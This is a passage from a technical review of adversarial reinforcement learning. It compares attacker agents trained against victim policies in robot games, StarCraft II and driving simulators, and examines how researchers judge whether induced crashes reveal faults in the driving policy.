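### Four robot games and StarCraft

Guo and colleagues compared their attack with the earlier one in four robot games and StarCraft II, training each attacker six times. Their attack took about 1.4 times as long to run. It did better in all five games, by these average margins:

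| Game | Measure | Advantage over the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Attacker's win rate | 8.2 points |
| You Shall Not Pass | Attacker's win rate | 24.1 points |
| Sumo with humanoids | Attacker's win rate | 14.6 points |
| Sumo with ants | Attacker's wins and draws | 37.5 points |
| StarCraft II | Attacker's win rate | 56.9 points |

At their best points in training, the StarCraft attackers won an average of 98% of games with the new method and 31% with the old one. The difference in harm to the victim was smaller. The victim won 46% of games against an ordinary opponent, 18% against the old attacker in one test (another test implies 36%), and 1% against the new attacker. Much of the new attacker's advantage came from winning games that the old one drew.

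The old attacker's weakness was also easy to fix. When Guo and colleagues removed the bonuses for kills and resources and rewarded only the result, both attacks reached 98%. Gleave and colleagues had already rewarded only results. An attacker who can choose its own reward may therefore not need the new objective in StarCraft. The bonuses did help the new attack learn faster, since it needed about 800,000 training iterations with them and 1.6 million without them.

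In a comment apparently left in the paper's supplement by mistake, a reviewer argues that the fair comparison is with an attacker trained to minimise the victim's reward. Guo and colleagues tested such an attacker. In the robot games, it was generally good at stopping the victim from winning but won less often itself, as one would expect from the sumo scores. In StarCraft, it never won or drew a game. The players start in opposite corners of a large map, and by the time the attacker finds the victim's base, the victim has an army. An attacker that also earns reward for its own resources learns to build an army first. The attacker's own reward therefore guides its training even when the only aim is to harm the victim.

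The StarCraft attacker may have been a strong player. When Guo and colleagues hid it from the victim, the victim's share of wins and draws rose only from 2% to 24%. Hiding the old attacker raised the victim's wins from 18% to 65%. The new attacker also avoided defeat in 92% of games against a second trained player that it had never met. Winning and losing are zero-sum and the sides start out equal, so a sound player could guarantee itself an even record. The defeats therefore prove a fault in the victim, but a less surprising one than falling over when it sees a robot on the ground.

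### An ant that jumps out of the ring

In sumo with ants, neither attack won many games, but the new attacker learned to force draws by jumping out of the ring immediately. A game is drawn if a player leaves the ring before touching its opponent, and the victim receives the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat. The victim's wins fell from 57% of games against the old attacker to 15% against the new one, while draws rose from 34% to 71%.

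Several results indicate that the problem is in the rules rather than the victim. Hiding the attacker from the victim made almost no difference, and the trick worked equally well against another ant. Retraining the victim did not make it more resistant, regardless of the mix of attacked and normal games. Gleave and colleagues had changed this rule so that a player who falls loses, and under their version the victim would win if the attacker used the trick.

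This is useful to the game's designer, but it is misleading as a measure of the victim, because the victim can do little about an opponent that leaves before the fight begins. Most of the victim's loss was probably unavoidable.

### What retraining protected against

Guo and colleagues also retrained each victim, which played half of its games against the attacker and half against a normal opponent. The choice of attacker for retraining mattered most in StarCraft. A victim retrained against the old attacker avoided defeat in 87% of games with that attacker but in only 4% with the new one. A victim retrained against the new attacker avoided defeat in 89% of games with the new one and 99% with the old. The gap was smaller in the robot games. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, the two retrained runners avoided defeat against the new attacker in 86% and 93% of games.

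Retraining against the new attacker did not damage ordinary play. The robots' win rates against normal opponents changed by between −1 and +7 points, and the StarCraft victim's rose from 46% to 83%. A gain that large suggests the StarCraft victim was not very good to begin with, which fits the idea that it lost to a better player. The attackers used to test the retrained victims were all trained before the victims changed, so the results don't show how the retrained victims would fare against a new attack.

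### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui and colleagues keep the same objective but add a prediction of the victim's next action to the attacker's input. The prediction comes from a second network, the imitator, which learns to copy the victim from recorded games while the attacker trains. In a stronger version, the imitator also learns to keep the attacker's reward low, so it becomes a slightly better player than the victim. This version won 72% of humanoid sumo contests, compared with 36% for the method of Guo and colleagues and 22% for that of Gleave and colleagues. In Kick and Defend the figures were 89%, 80% and 48%. In You Shall Not Pass the prediction did not help (67% against 68%). The ants again mostly learned to force draws. The method requires more knowledge of the victim, since the imitator has to learn from the victim's states and actions as well as its rewards.

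### Attackers that are nobody's opponent

The neutral units that Peng and colleagues added to StarCraft battles were harder to train because they belonged to neither army, so they had no reward of their own that rose when the victims lost. Peng and colleagues also assume that the victims' reward is private, so the units cannot be trained on the negative of that reward.

Peng and colleagues reward the attackers for visible signs of the victims' failure. A designer lists the ways in which the victims can fail, which Peng and colleagues call failure paths. The two main ones are damage to the victims and delays to their task. For driving, their examples are a collision, a late arrival and driving against the traffic. The designer then gives each path a weight $W_j$, and the attacker's reward is the weighted sum $\sum_j W_j R_j$, where $R_j$ measures progress along path $j$.

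To compute this sum at every step, the attackers would have to see the whole battlefield, and they see only what is near them. They do learn at the end whether the victims succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore train a network with a memory, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), to guess each step's reward from the attackers' partial observations $o_t$. Its error for a whole game is

$$L = \Big(R_{end} - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2,$$

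where $M(o_t)$ is the guess at step $t$, and $R_{end}$ is zero if the victims succeeded and large if they failed. The guesses for a game only have to add up to the right total. Over many games, the network can learn which observations tend to come before a failure and give them more of the reward.

Peng and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack reduced success by 96%, 90%, 87% and 96% on four StarCraft maps, and by 80% and 40% in highway and intersection driving. Their detailed results show that the StarCraft figures are percentage points. The driving figures are too low on either reading:

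| Task | Success without attack | Success under attack | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1m (one Marine against one) | 100% | 4% | 96 | 96% |
| 1c_vs_30zg (one Colossus against 30 Zerglings) | 100% | 10% | 90 | 90% |
| 8m | 95% | 8% | 87 | 92% |
| MMM | 96% | 0% | 96 | 100% |
| Highway | 100% | 12% | 88 | 88% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% | 44 | 61% |

Three attacking cars faced three victims on the highway and one at the intersection, with two other vehicles in each scene. Three cars can box a victim in much more easily than one can, so the results are weak evidence of what a single hostile driver could do. In StarCraft, Peng and colleagues tried one to three attackers on some maps and found that more attackers did more damage, but they don't state how many they used for the falls in the table. The success rates also don't show how the victims failed, because a late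 car and a crashed car both count as failures.

The estimated reward worked better than the negative of the victims' reward in most tests, although it needs less information. On 8m, it lowered the victims' win rate by about 80 points, compared with 20, and with two attackers it needed 2 million training games instead of 18 million. On the highway, it caused a fall of about 90 points, compared with about 25. On the hardest StarCraft map that Peng and colleagues tried, both rewards lowered the win rate by about 90 points. They explain that an attacker trained on the negative of the victims' reward learns little early on because the victims are still winning, so it gets almost nothing but penalties.

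Defending against the bystanders was difficult. Retraining one StarCraft team against three of them raised its win rate under attack from zero to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. With PATROL, a defence designed for two-player zero-sum games, a single Marine's win rate under attack was 82%, but it fell to 38% when Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

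### What each attacker has to know

All these attackers need many practice games against the frozen victim, and none needs the victim's weights. They differ in what else they must know:

| What the attacker maximises | What it must know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | Its own reward | When it can profit without harming the victim |
| The negative of the victim's reward | The victim's reward at each step | When it must first build up its own strength |
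| Its own reward minus the victim's | Both rewards at each step | When both sides share one reward |
| Visible signs of failure | Whether the victim failed, and what failure looks like | When the designer picks the wrong signs |

In a zero-sum game, attackers can be dangerous knowing only their own reward, because whatever they gain, the victims lose. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) attacks whole teams in two-team zero-sum games, using attackers that see only part of the field. It trains a separate policy for each number of opponents in view and switches between these policies during the game.

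In a cooperative team, every member receives the same reward, so an attacker trained to maximise its own reward would learn to help the team. Maximising the difference between its reward and a teammate's would not work either, because that difference is always zero. Attackers inside StarCraft teams therefore minimise the team's reward or earn reward for its losses. Liu and colleagues, who studied attackers with partial control, call minimising the victim's value a standard objective.

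An attacker that maximizes the difference can also fail to harm the victim when the rewards are separate. Suppose an attacker can either trade with the victim, which earns the attacker 10 and the victim 5, or ruin the deal so that both get nothing. Trading gives a difference of 5 and ruining the deal gives 0, so the attacker trades. If the attacker counted the victim's reward three times, trading would score −5 and it would ruin the deal. Guo and colleagues tried weights between 1 and 4 and found little change, but their games offered few chances for mutual gain. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference in a setting where this problem hardly arises. The attacker disturbs a walking robot's sensors and motors and earns its own reward when the robot fails, so its gain and the robot's loss largely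 coincide.

Rewarding the attacker for signs that the victim is failing requires the least access to the victim, but someone must judge what counts as failure. A bystander rewarded for delaying a driver may learn to block the road, which would stop any driver. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves part of this judgement to a language model, which redesigns the attacker's reward during training. The attacker has no access to the victim's network, but it sees the victim's observations as well as its own.

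Lauffer and colleagues never reward the attacker for harm, so that it remains a sensible partner for someone. It learns only to cooperate with an invented partner, the manipulator, which is rewarded when the attacker and the victim do badly together. The manipulator can cause this only indirectly, by playing so that any agent that learns to work with it will play badly with the victim. To train the manipulator, the algorithm simulates the attacker's next few learning steps and calculates how changing the manipulator's play would change the result. The manipulator is needed only during training. In a zero-sum game, restricting the attacker to sensible play changes nothing, because beating the victim is already the sensible way to play against it.

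An attacker trained only to minimise the victim's reward may accept any harm to itself. Guo and colleagues give the example of a hostile car that crashes into the victim regardless of its own safety. They consider this unrealistic for many applications.

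## Can another car make a driving policy crash?

A car can make the driving policy behind it crash just by speeding up and slowing down. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden trained a lead car to make the car behind run into it, which happened more than 11,000 times in simulation. They limited the lead car's speed and braking because earlier attackers had often caused crashes that were the attacker's fault.

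### Crashes that were the attacker's fault

A hostile car with no limits can simply ram its victim. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained such a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Its reward at each step was

$$R_t = 200\,\eta_t - d_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is 1 if the two cars have collided and 0 otherwise, and $d_t$ is the distance between them. The attacker earned the most by reaching the victim quickly and hitting it. It lost nothing for breaking traffic rules or wrecking itself.

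Behzadan and Munir attacked two driving programs, one trained by reinforcement learning and one, called Olethros, that plans ahead using a model of the car's motion. On average over 100 runs, the attacker hit Olethros after 22.44 seconds and the learned driver after 51.31 seconds. The attacker also needed only about 470 practice drives to learn to hit Olethros, compared with about 890 for the learned driver. Behzadan and Munir concluded that the learned driver was more resilient to deliberate collisions. In the journal version, Behzadan and Munir (2019) add that the damage was almost the same for both, at 44.7% and 46.4%.

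Kuutti and colleagues object that the attacker in the published examples came from behind at high speed. The victim could do little about it, and on a real road the attacker would be to blame. The time until a collision is also a doubtful measure of the victim's skill, because a car chasing from behind takes longer to catch a faster victim, even one that is bad at avoiding collisions.

*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) similarly criticizes attackers designed only to cause danger, because they can produce strange crashes, including head-on collisions and cars that hit each other rear to rear. Hao and colleagues therefore also reward the attacker for driving like the people in recorded traffic.

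An older method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Engineers first used it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. Their search algorithm controlled both the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's measurements of them. Its reward was

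$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian,} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at each step before that,} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a crash.} \end{cases}$$

$M$ measures how far the movements and sensor errors are from their expected values, and $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The best total therefore comes from the crash that needs the least unusual behaviour.

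The car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues adapted it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle, so it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. In two of the three scenarios they tested, a pedestrian in the road moved towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. In the other, the pedestrian walked almost normally, and the researchers blamed the car for noticing too late.

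In the reinforcement learning search, the only crash that was the car's fault scored −1.7, which made it by far the least unusual of the three. The other two scored −62 and −52. Three scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is to be expected, since a careful driver should at least be able to cope with ordinary behaviour.

Koren and colleagues suggest searching only for crashes that are the car's fault, which requires formal rules for deciding fault. A follow-up, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), uses such rules. Kuutti and colleagues also object that the original study tested only a simple rule-based driver and let the search interfere with its sensors. A crash caused by false sensor readings does not necessarily mean that the driver made bad decisions.

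### A lead car with limits

Kuutti and colleagues changed the situation so that the victim would normally be at fault. Two cars drive along a straight highway, and the attacker is in front. The follower is a neural network that controls only its own speed and tries to stay two seconds behind the lead car. This distance in time is called the time headway:

$$t_h = \frac{x_{rel}}{v_f},$$

where $x_{rel}$ is the gap between the cars in metres and $v_f$ is the follower's speed in metres per second. A follower travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 50 metres has a time headway of 2 seconds. If the gap shrinks to 10 metres at the same speed, the headway is 0.4 seconds.

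Every 40 milliseconds, the attacker receives four numbers: the follower's speed, the follower's acceleration, the difference between the two cars' speeds, and the time headway. It then chooses its own acceleration for the next step. It can't steer, and it has no access to the follower's network or sensors. Its reward is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\, 100\right).$$

The attacker earns a reward of 0.5 per step at a headway of 2 seconds and 2.5 at 0.4 seconds. The cap stops the reward from growing without limit as the gap between the cars approaches zero. It takes effect at a headway of 0.01 seconds, which is a gap of 25 centimetres at 25 m/s.

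A crash ends the drive, so the attacker gives up all the reward it could have earned later. Crashing still earns more because future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Keeping the follower at two seconds forever would earn a discounted total of $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, while a crash earns 100 in a single step. The reward does not penalise the attacker for being hit.

The limits on its driving separate this attacker from Behzadan and Munir's. Its acceleration must stay between −6 and 2 m/s², so it can brake hard, dropping from 30 to 17 m/s in just over two seconds, but it speeds up much more slowly. Kuutti and colleagues tested four speed ranges, including the 17 to 30 m/s range in which the followers had trained. The other three allowed a lower minimum of 12 m/s, a higher maximum of 35 m/s, or both.

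Each drive also had a new road friction coefficient, from 0.4 on a slippery road to 1.0 on a dry one. Stopping takes longer on a slippery road, but neither car could sense the friction, so the attacker had to learn behaviour that worked in varied conditions.

### The count of crashes

One of the two followers had learned by imitation, copying examples of driving, and the other by reinforcement learning. For each follower and speed range, Kuutti and colleagues trained an attacker from scratch five times, with 2,500 drives of up to five minutes in each training run. The table gives averages over the five runs.

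| Lead car's speed range | Crashes per run, imitation policy | Crashes per run, reinforcement-learning policy | Drives until the imitation policy's first crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 | 563.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 | 579.2 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 | 245.3 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 | 1,030.8 |

Each policy completed 50,000 drives, with five runs of 2,500 drives in each of four speed ranges. The imitation policy crashed in 11,227 of its drives (22.5%) and the reinforcement-learning policy in 16 (0.03%). These counts are five times the sum of the average crashes per run in each speed range, which is 2,245.4 for the imitation policy and 3.2 for the reinforcement-learning policy.

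These figures include all the drives in which the attacker was still learning, so a fully trained attacker would probably have caused crashes more often. This matters more for the reinforcement-learning policy than for the imitation policy, which clearly failed. Sixteen crashes in 50,000 drives might mean that the reinforcement-learning policy was close to safe, or that the attackers had only begun to learn how to make it crash. Kuutti and colleagues write that these crashes came at the very end of training, but they also report that the first one came at drive 922 of 2,500, on average, when the speed range was 12 to 35 m/s.

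The imitation policy crashed often even at the speeds it had trained for, so unfamiliar speeds can't explain its failure. It crashed more often when the lead car was allowed to drive more slowly, and less often when only the lead car's top speed was raised. The reinforcement-learning policy crashed only when the lead car could go faster than 30 m/s, which was outside the policy's training range.

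Many of the imitation policy's crashes were probably avoidable. The other follower faced attackers trained against it under the same limits, and it never crashed in two of the four speed ranges. Putting it behind the attackers that had made the imitation policy crash would be a more direct test, but Kuutti and colleagues don't report doing this. They also don't say how many of the crashes happened on slippery roads.

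The results are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning produces safer drivers than imitation does, because they compare only one policy of each kind and the two differed in more than their training method. The reinforcement-learning policy had a memory of earlier steps and received its own acceleration as an input, while the imitation policy had neither.

### What ten hours of testing had missed

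Both followers had already passed a more conventional test. Their designers had written a set of manoeuvres for the lead car, including emergency ones, and varied the details at random over ten hours of simulated driving. The test used the same acceleration limits and range of road friction as the later attacks, and the lead car drove at 17 to 40 m/s.

| Result of the ten-hour test | Imitation policy | Reinforcement-learning policy |
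|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap | 23.8 m | 7.8 m |
| Shortest time headway | 1.74 s | 1.11 s |
| Average time headway | 1.99 s | 2.01 s |

Under attack, the imitation policy crashed about 700 times as often as the other policy. It had looked like the safer of the two behind an ordinary driver, where it kept a steady distance and never came within 20 metres of the lead car.

The absence of crashes in the manual test is weak evidence that the method is effective, though Kuutti and colleagues present it as such, because the manual test lasted only ten hours and the attackers drove for more than 8,000 simulated hours. The attackers needed an average of 245 to 1,031 five-minute drives, or about 20 to 86 hours, to cause the imitation policy's first crash, so ten hours of adversarial training might well have found nothing either. The attackers' advantage is that they build on what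 works, so after a first success they could cause hundreds more crashes. Nobody ran the manual manoeuvres for 8,000 hours, so we don't know how many crashes they would have found in that time.

### Speeding up behind a braking car

The attacks exposed a flaw in the imitation policy, which accelerated to close the gap whenever the time headway was above two seconds, even if the lead car was braking and the follower was already much faster.

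Suppose the follower is moving at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a car that has slowed to 17 m/s. The headway is 2.4 seconds, so the policy speeds up. But the gap is already shrinking by 8 metres every second and would reach the target of 50 metres in 1.25 seconds without any acceleration. A sensible driver would prepare to brake. The policy's inputs included the difference in speed, which was enough information for it to do the same.

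Attackers found at least two ways to exploit this. Both open a gap that the follower speeds up to close, then leave it too little room to stop. In one training run, the lead car kept switching between high and low speeds until the follower was close and accelerating hard, then braked as sharply as it could. In another, the lead car slowed down, waited for the follower to slow down too, and accelerated to its top speed. The follower sped up after it, and the lead car braked once the follower was approaching at high acceleration.

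Separate training runs produced different tactics because reinforcement learning depends heavily on chance. Each attacker starts with different random behaviour, and training reinforces whatever first brings the follower closer. Once a tactic works, training does little to encourage others, so each run tended to settle on one kind of crash. A developer who trains only one attacker may therefore fix one weakness and miss others.

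A run may also end without a crash. The table's average of 245.3 drives can't come from five runs, because the average of five whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.2. Kuutti and colleagues probably averaged over fewer runs for that figure, perhaps because at least one attacker never made the imitation policy crash.

### Newer driving policies under attack

The following cars studied in 2020 controlled only their speed. Recent policies plan a whole path through traffic, and some work directly from camera images. Researchers now usually test them in closed loop, where the policy's own actions affect what it encounters next. Comparing a policy's plans with a recording instead can mislead. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that results on recorded adversarial scenes did not track safety in closed loop. In its closed-loop tests on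 NeuroNCAP, a benchmark of staged dangers, two recent planners crashed in 28.0% and 37.5% of cases before any retraining.

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, attacked UniAD and VAD, two well-known policies that turn camera images into a planned path. They took 500 short segments of real traffic recorded by Waymo and ran each one twice. In the first run, the other cars repeated their recorded movements while the researchers noted the path of the policy under test. A network trained on real traffic then proposed 32 possible paths for one nearby car, and the researchers scored each path by

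$$\text{Score} = p \cdot c^{\,w_c} \cdot e^{-w_j J}.$$

Here $p$ is the likelihood the network assigns to the path, $c$ is higher the sooner the path would lead to a collision, and $J$ measures how jerky the motion is. The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ set the importance of danger and smoothness. In the second run, the nearby car followed the path with the highest score. This approach replaces Kuutti's fixed limits with a score that favors plausible driving.

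UniAD completed 86.7% of segments in ordinary traffic but 39.8% under attack. VAD's completion rate fell from 80.6% to 40.8%. A segment may end early for reasons other than a crash, so these figures don't give exact crash rates, but the policies' collision-avoidance scores also fell sharply.

The simulator had no real camera, so a second network generated the images. UniAD detected objects less accurately in these images than in real photographs, scoring 18.5 instead of 37.9 on a standard measure. Poor images can't explain the whole drop in driving performance under attack, because both policies also saw generated images in ordinary traffic. But they may have made it harder for the policies to detect the attacking car in time.

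*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports crash rates directly. Its attack, ADV-0, also picks one of 32 possible paths for a nearby car, but it chooses the path expected to leave the victim with the lowest total reward, so an attacker can also gain by making the victim stall or leave its lane. The tests covered two planners trained on recorded driving. PlanTF, which scores several possible paths and picks one, crashed in 22.0% of scenes with replayed traffic and 42.0% under attack. The crash rate for SMART, which builds its path piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, rose from 25.5% to 46.0%.

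*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports a similar rise in crashes, from 18.65% of normal scenes to 40.31% of adversarial ones, for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on replayed traffic.

The crash rates without an attack are far too high to represent real driving. One likely reason is that replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. If the policy drives more slowly than the person in the recording, the car behind may run into it. The increase under attack is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

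The attacking car in these two path-selection methods doesn't react either. It chooses its path using the victim's earlier behaviour, then follows it to the end, whereas Kuutti's lead car adjusted its acceleration 25 times a second. A fixed path is easier to dodge if the victim notices the danger. In another ADV-0 test, a victim that replayed its recorded movements crashed in 91.1% of scenes, compared with 40.7% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Reacting to the traffic apparently prevented many of the planned collisions. But an attacker that can't react may also hit a victim that has already made room, and such a crash is weak evidence about how well the victim drives.

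A policy's crash rate also doesn't measure how severe its crashes are. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked three driving policies with small groups of cars. BITS, a partly learned planner, crashed in 25.7% of runs, while two rule-based policies each crashed in 51.4%. But the average impact speed in BITS's crashes was 19.7 m/s, compared with just over 2 m/s for the other two.

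## Which crashes show a fault in the driving policy?

A crash shows a fault in the driving policy if a careful driver in the same position would have avoided it. Many crashes don't meet this standard, because an attacker without limits can ram its victim. Researchers have tried to identify the ones that do by asking who was to blame under the rules of the road, whether the car had room to escape, or what a reference driver would have done. Comparison with a reference driver is the most informative of these tests, but there is good reason to doubt how well existing reference drivers represent a careful human.

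### Who hit whom

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for driving policies that assigns fault from the positions and speeds of the two cars at the moment of contact. It uses categories adapted from nuPlan, an older benchmark.

| Situation at contact | Example | Does the crash count against the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's car is standing still | Another car rolls into it in a queue | No |
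| The other car is standing still | The policy drives into a parked car | Yes |
| The other car is ahead and the gap is closing | The policy runs into a car that is braking | Yes |
| The other car is behind | The driver behind brakes too late | Only if the policy was changing lanes |
| The other car is alongside | Two cars scrape doors | Only if the policy was changing lanes |

A car counts as standing still below 0.1 m/s, and a gap counts as closing if it shrinks faster than 0.5 m/s. The policy's car counts as changing lanes only if it overlaps at least two lanes and drifts more than 0.3 metres sideways. Requiring both avoids wrongly blaming the policy on curved or narrow roads. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts against the policy.

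These categories are easy to apply and remove some of the worst distortions. A policy would usually not be blamed when another car sped into it from behind. The imitation policy in the 2020 car-following study would be blamed for all its crashes, because it hit the car ahead each time.

Distelzweig and colleagues also found many at-fault crashes without any attacker. They trained a policy by self-play, so the other cars were copies of itself. The policy almost never caused a crash among its copies, but its at-fault crash rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Further training did not steadily reduce that rate. The rate was highest when the other cars replayed recorded movements, though some of those crashes may not have been the policy's fault in any ordinary sense.

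The categories describe the moment of contact and ignore what led up to it. If a car swerves into the policy's lane a few metres ahead and the policy runs into it, the crash counts as the policy's fault, even if nobody could have stopped in time. A small difference in the cars' positions at contact can also change whether the policy is blamed. "Ahead" means within a 60-degree cone, 30 degrees to each side. Suppose the angle is measured between the centres of two cars that are 1.8 metres wide and touch side to side. If the swerving car's centre is 4 metres further forward, the angle is 24 degrees and the crash counts as the policy's fault. If it is 2.5 metres further forward, the angle is 36 degrees and the crash doesn't count as the policy's fault, although the swerve was nearly the same.

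(Blame makes little difference to the benchmark's overall score. Any crash ends the drive, and a policy that hasn't reached its goal scores zero whoever was at fault.)

### Room to escape

Another approach is to ask whether the car physically had room to avoid the crash. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, check the last two seconds before impact. They call a crash avoidable if, at any instant in that time, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more free road ahead than

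$$d_{stop} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $a$ is its maximum braking, set at 6.5 m/s². The first term is the distance the car covers while braking to a stop, and the 1.5 metres are a safety margin. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs $400/13 + 1.5$, or about 32 metres.

The formula leaves out reaction time. A driver at 20 m/s who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking travels 15 metres in that time, and so needs about 47 metres to stop. The formula also treats the vehicle ahead as stationary. If that vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, the driver only has to slow by 10 m/s to avoid hitting it, and the gap shrinks by less than 8 metres at the same braking rate. The test can therefore be too harsh or too lenient. Ghazal and colleagues chose the numbers without an outside standard, and call the result weak evidence of a flaw that engineers could correct.

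The tested crashes came from CARLA, a driving simulator, where two attacking cars surrounded the victim on a highway map. A small language model generated the attackers' speeds and positions for each 10 seconds of a one-minute drive. A stronger model advised it whenever crashes were no longer becoming more frequent or happening sooner. The rival methods were PAFOT, which evolves scenarios by repeated selection and variation, and ChatScene, which uses a language model to turn written descriptions into scenarios.

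| Driver and target speed | Attack method | Share of crashes that were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot, 60 mph | ChatScene | 23.6% |
| CARLA autopilot, 60 mph | PAFOT | 30.9% |
| CARLA autopilot, 60 mph | Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% |
| TransFuser, 60 mph set-up | Teach-to-Crash | 84.1% |
| CARLA autopilot, 48 mph | ChatScene | 78.7% |
| CARLA autopilot, 48 mph | PAFOT | 30.8% |
| CARLA autopilot, 48 mph | Teach-to-Crash | 80.3% |

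Teach-to-Crash had the highest share of avoidable crashes at both speeds, but the evidence that it is better at finding them is weak. At 60 mph, its share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 18 points, twice its lead over PAFOT. At 48 mph, it was less than 2 points ahead of ChatScene. Teach-to-Crash's language model also had instructions to prefer avoidable crashes.

The victim's speed mattered more than the method in two of the three cases. By the formula, a car needs 57 metres of free road at 60 mph but only 37 metres at 48 mph, so more crashes should pass the test at the lower speed. That can't be the whole explanation, because PAFOT's share did not change.

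A much larger share of crashes were avoidable for TransFuser, a learned driving policy, than for the autopilot. The published figures imply that TransFuser crashed less often overall, in about 74 of every 100 scenarios compared with 91 for the autopilot. But about 62 of TransFuser's 74 crashes were avoidable, compared with only 37 of the autopilot's 91, so by this rough test TransFuser looks worse on the crashes that suggest a fault in the policy.

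### A careful driver in the same seat

The most direct test is to replace the victim with another driver and see whether the crash still happens. This applies the idea of avoidable loss to a single crash, but compares the victim with a fixed reference driver instead of the best response.

The reference driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car on highways at up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The text from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, forbids such a system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, the regulation refers to a "competent and careful" human driver, and an annex offers two computer models of one:

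- The Japanese model notices a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It waits 1.15 seconds, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s² if a collision is less than two seconds away.
- The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet. After a delay of 0.75 seconds, it brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² for a moderate risk and 6 m/s² for an imminent collision.

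Neither model can steer.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use these drivers to judge crashes caused by an attacker called CARS. After each crash, they keep the attacker's path fixed and rerun the scene with a reference driver controlling the victim's speed. The crash is attributable to the policy if

$$C(\text{policy}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C(\text{reference driver}) = 0,$$

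where $C$ is 1 if the drive ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't.

CARS chooses its attacker from the cars around the victim. Ten times a second, a classifier scores each car on 13 features, such as its distance, its closing speed and the time left before a collision. The highest-scoring car becomes the attacker, but a new car takes over only after it has ranked first for five steps in a row. This keeps the attacker from changing every time another car briefly comes close. In tests, the car the researchers labelled as the attacker was among the top three 97.8% of the time. Between 12% and 16% of drives needed a change of attacker.

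A diffusion model generates the attacker's driving. This is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, in this case short sequences of accelerations and turns from recorded city traffic. The model describes each movement with a mixture of eight bell curves. With a single curve, if some drivers brake and others swerve in the same situation, the model tends to produce a movement in between that few drivers would make.

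Xiao and colleagues then train the model further with PPO. The attacker earns reward for closing in on the victim and for hitting it, and receives a small penalty for each step. They describe this as training for attributable crashes, but the published reward has no term for the reference driver. The share of attributable crashes is probably high because the attacker accelerates and brakes moderately. Its peak acceleration or braking per drive averaged 2.3 m/s², while one rival's averaged 29 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach.

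### How many crashes were attributable

The table gives the share of crashes that each reference driver avoided in the rerun. The Fuzzy Safety Model was the main reference, and the other two were checks. RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety) is a related set of rules for keeping a safe distance.

| Attacker and traffic | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
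| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabout traffic | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT, city streets | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

On city streets, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the crashes that CARS caused, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. Only one or two of the drivers avoided each of the remaining 24%, so whether those crashes show a fault in the driving policy depends on which driver is used as the reference.

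The share of crashes that the main reference driver would have avoided was about half as large for SafeSim, the next-best method, as for CARS. SafeSim's share is based on only 29 crashes, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. More than nine in ten of STRIVE's crashes show little about the policy, because the main reference driver would have crashed too.

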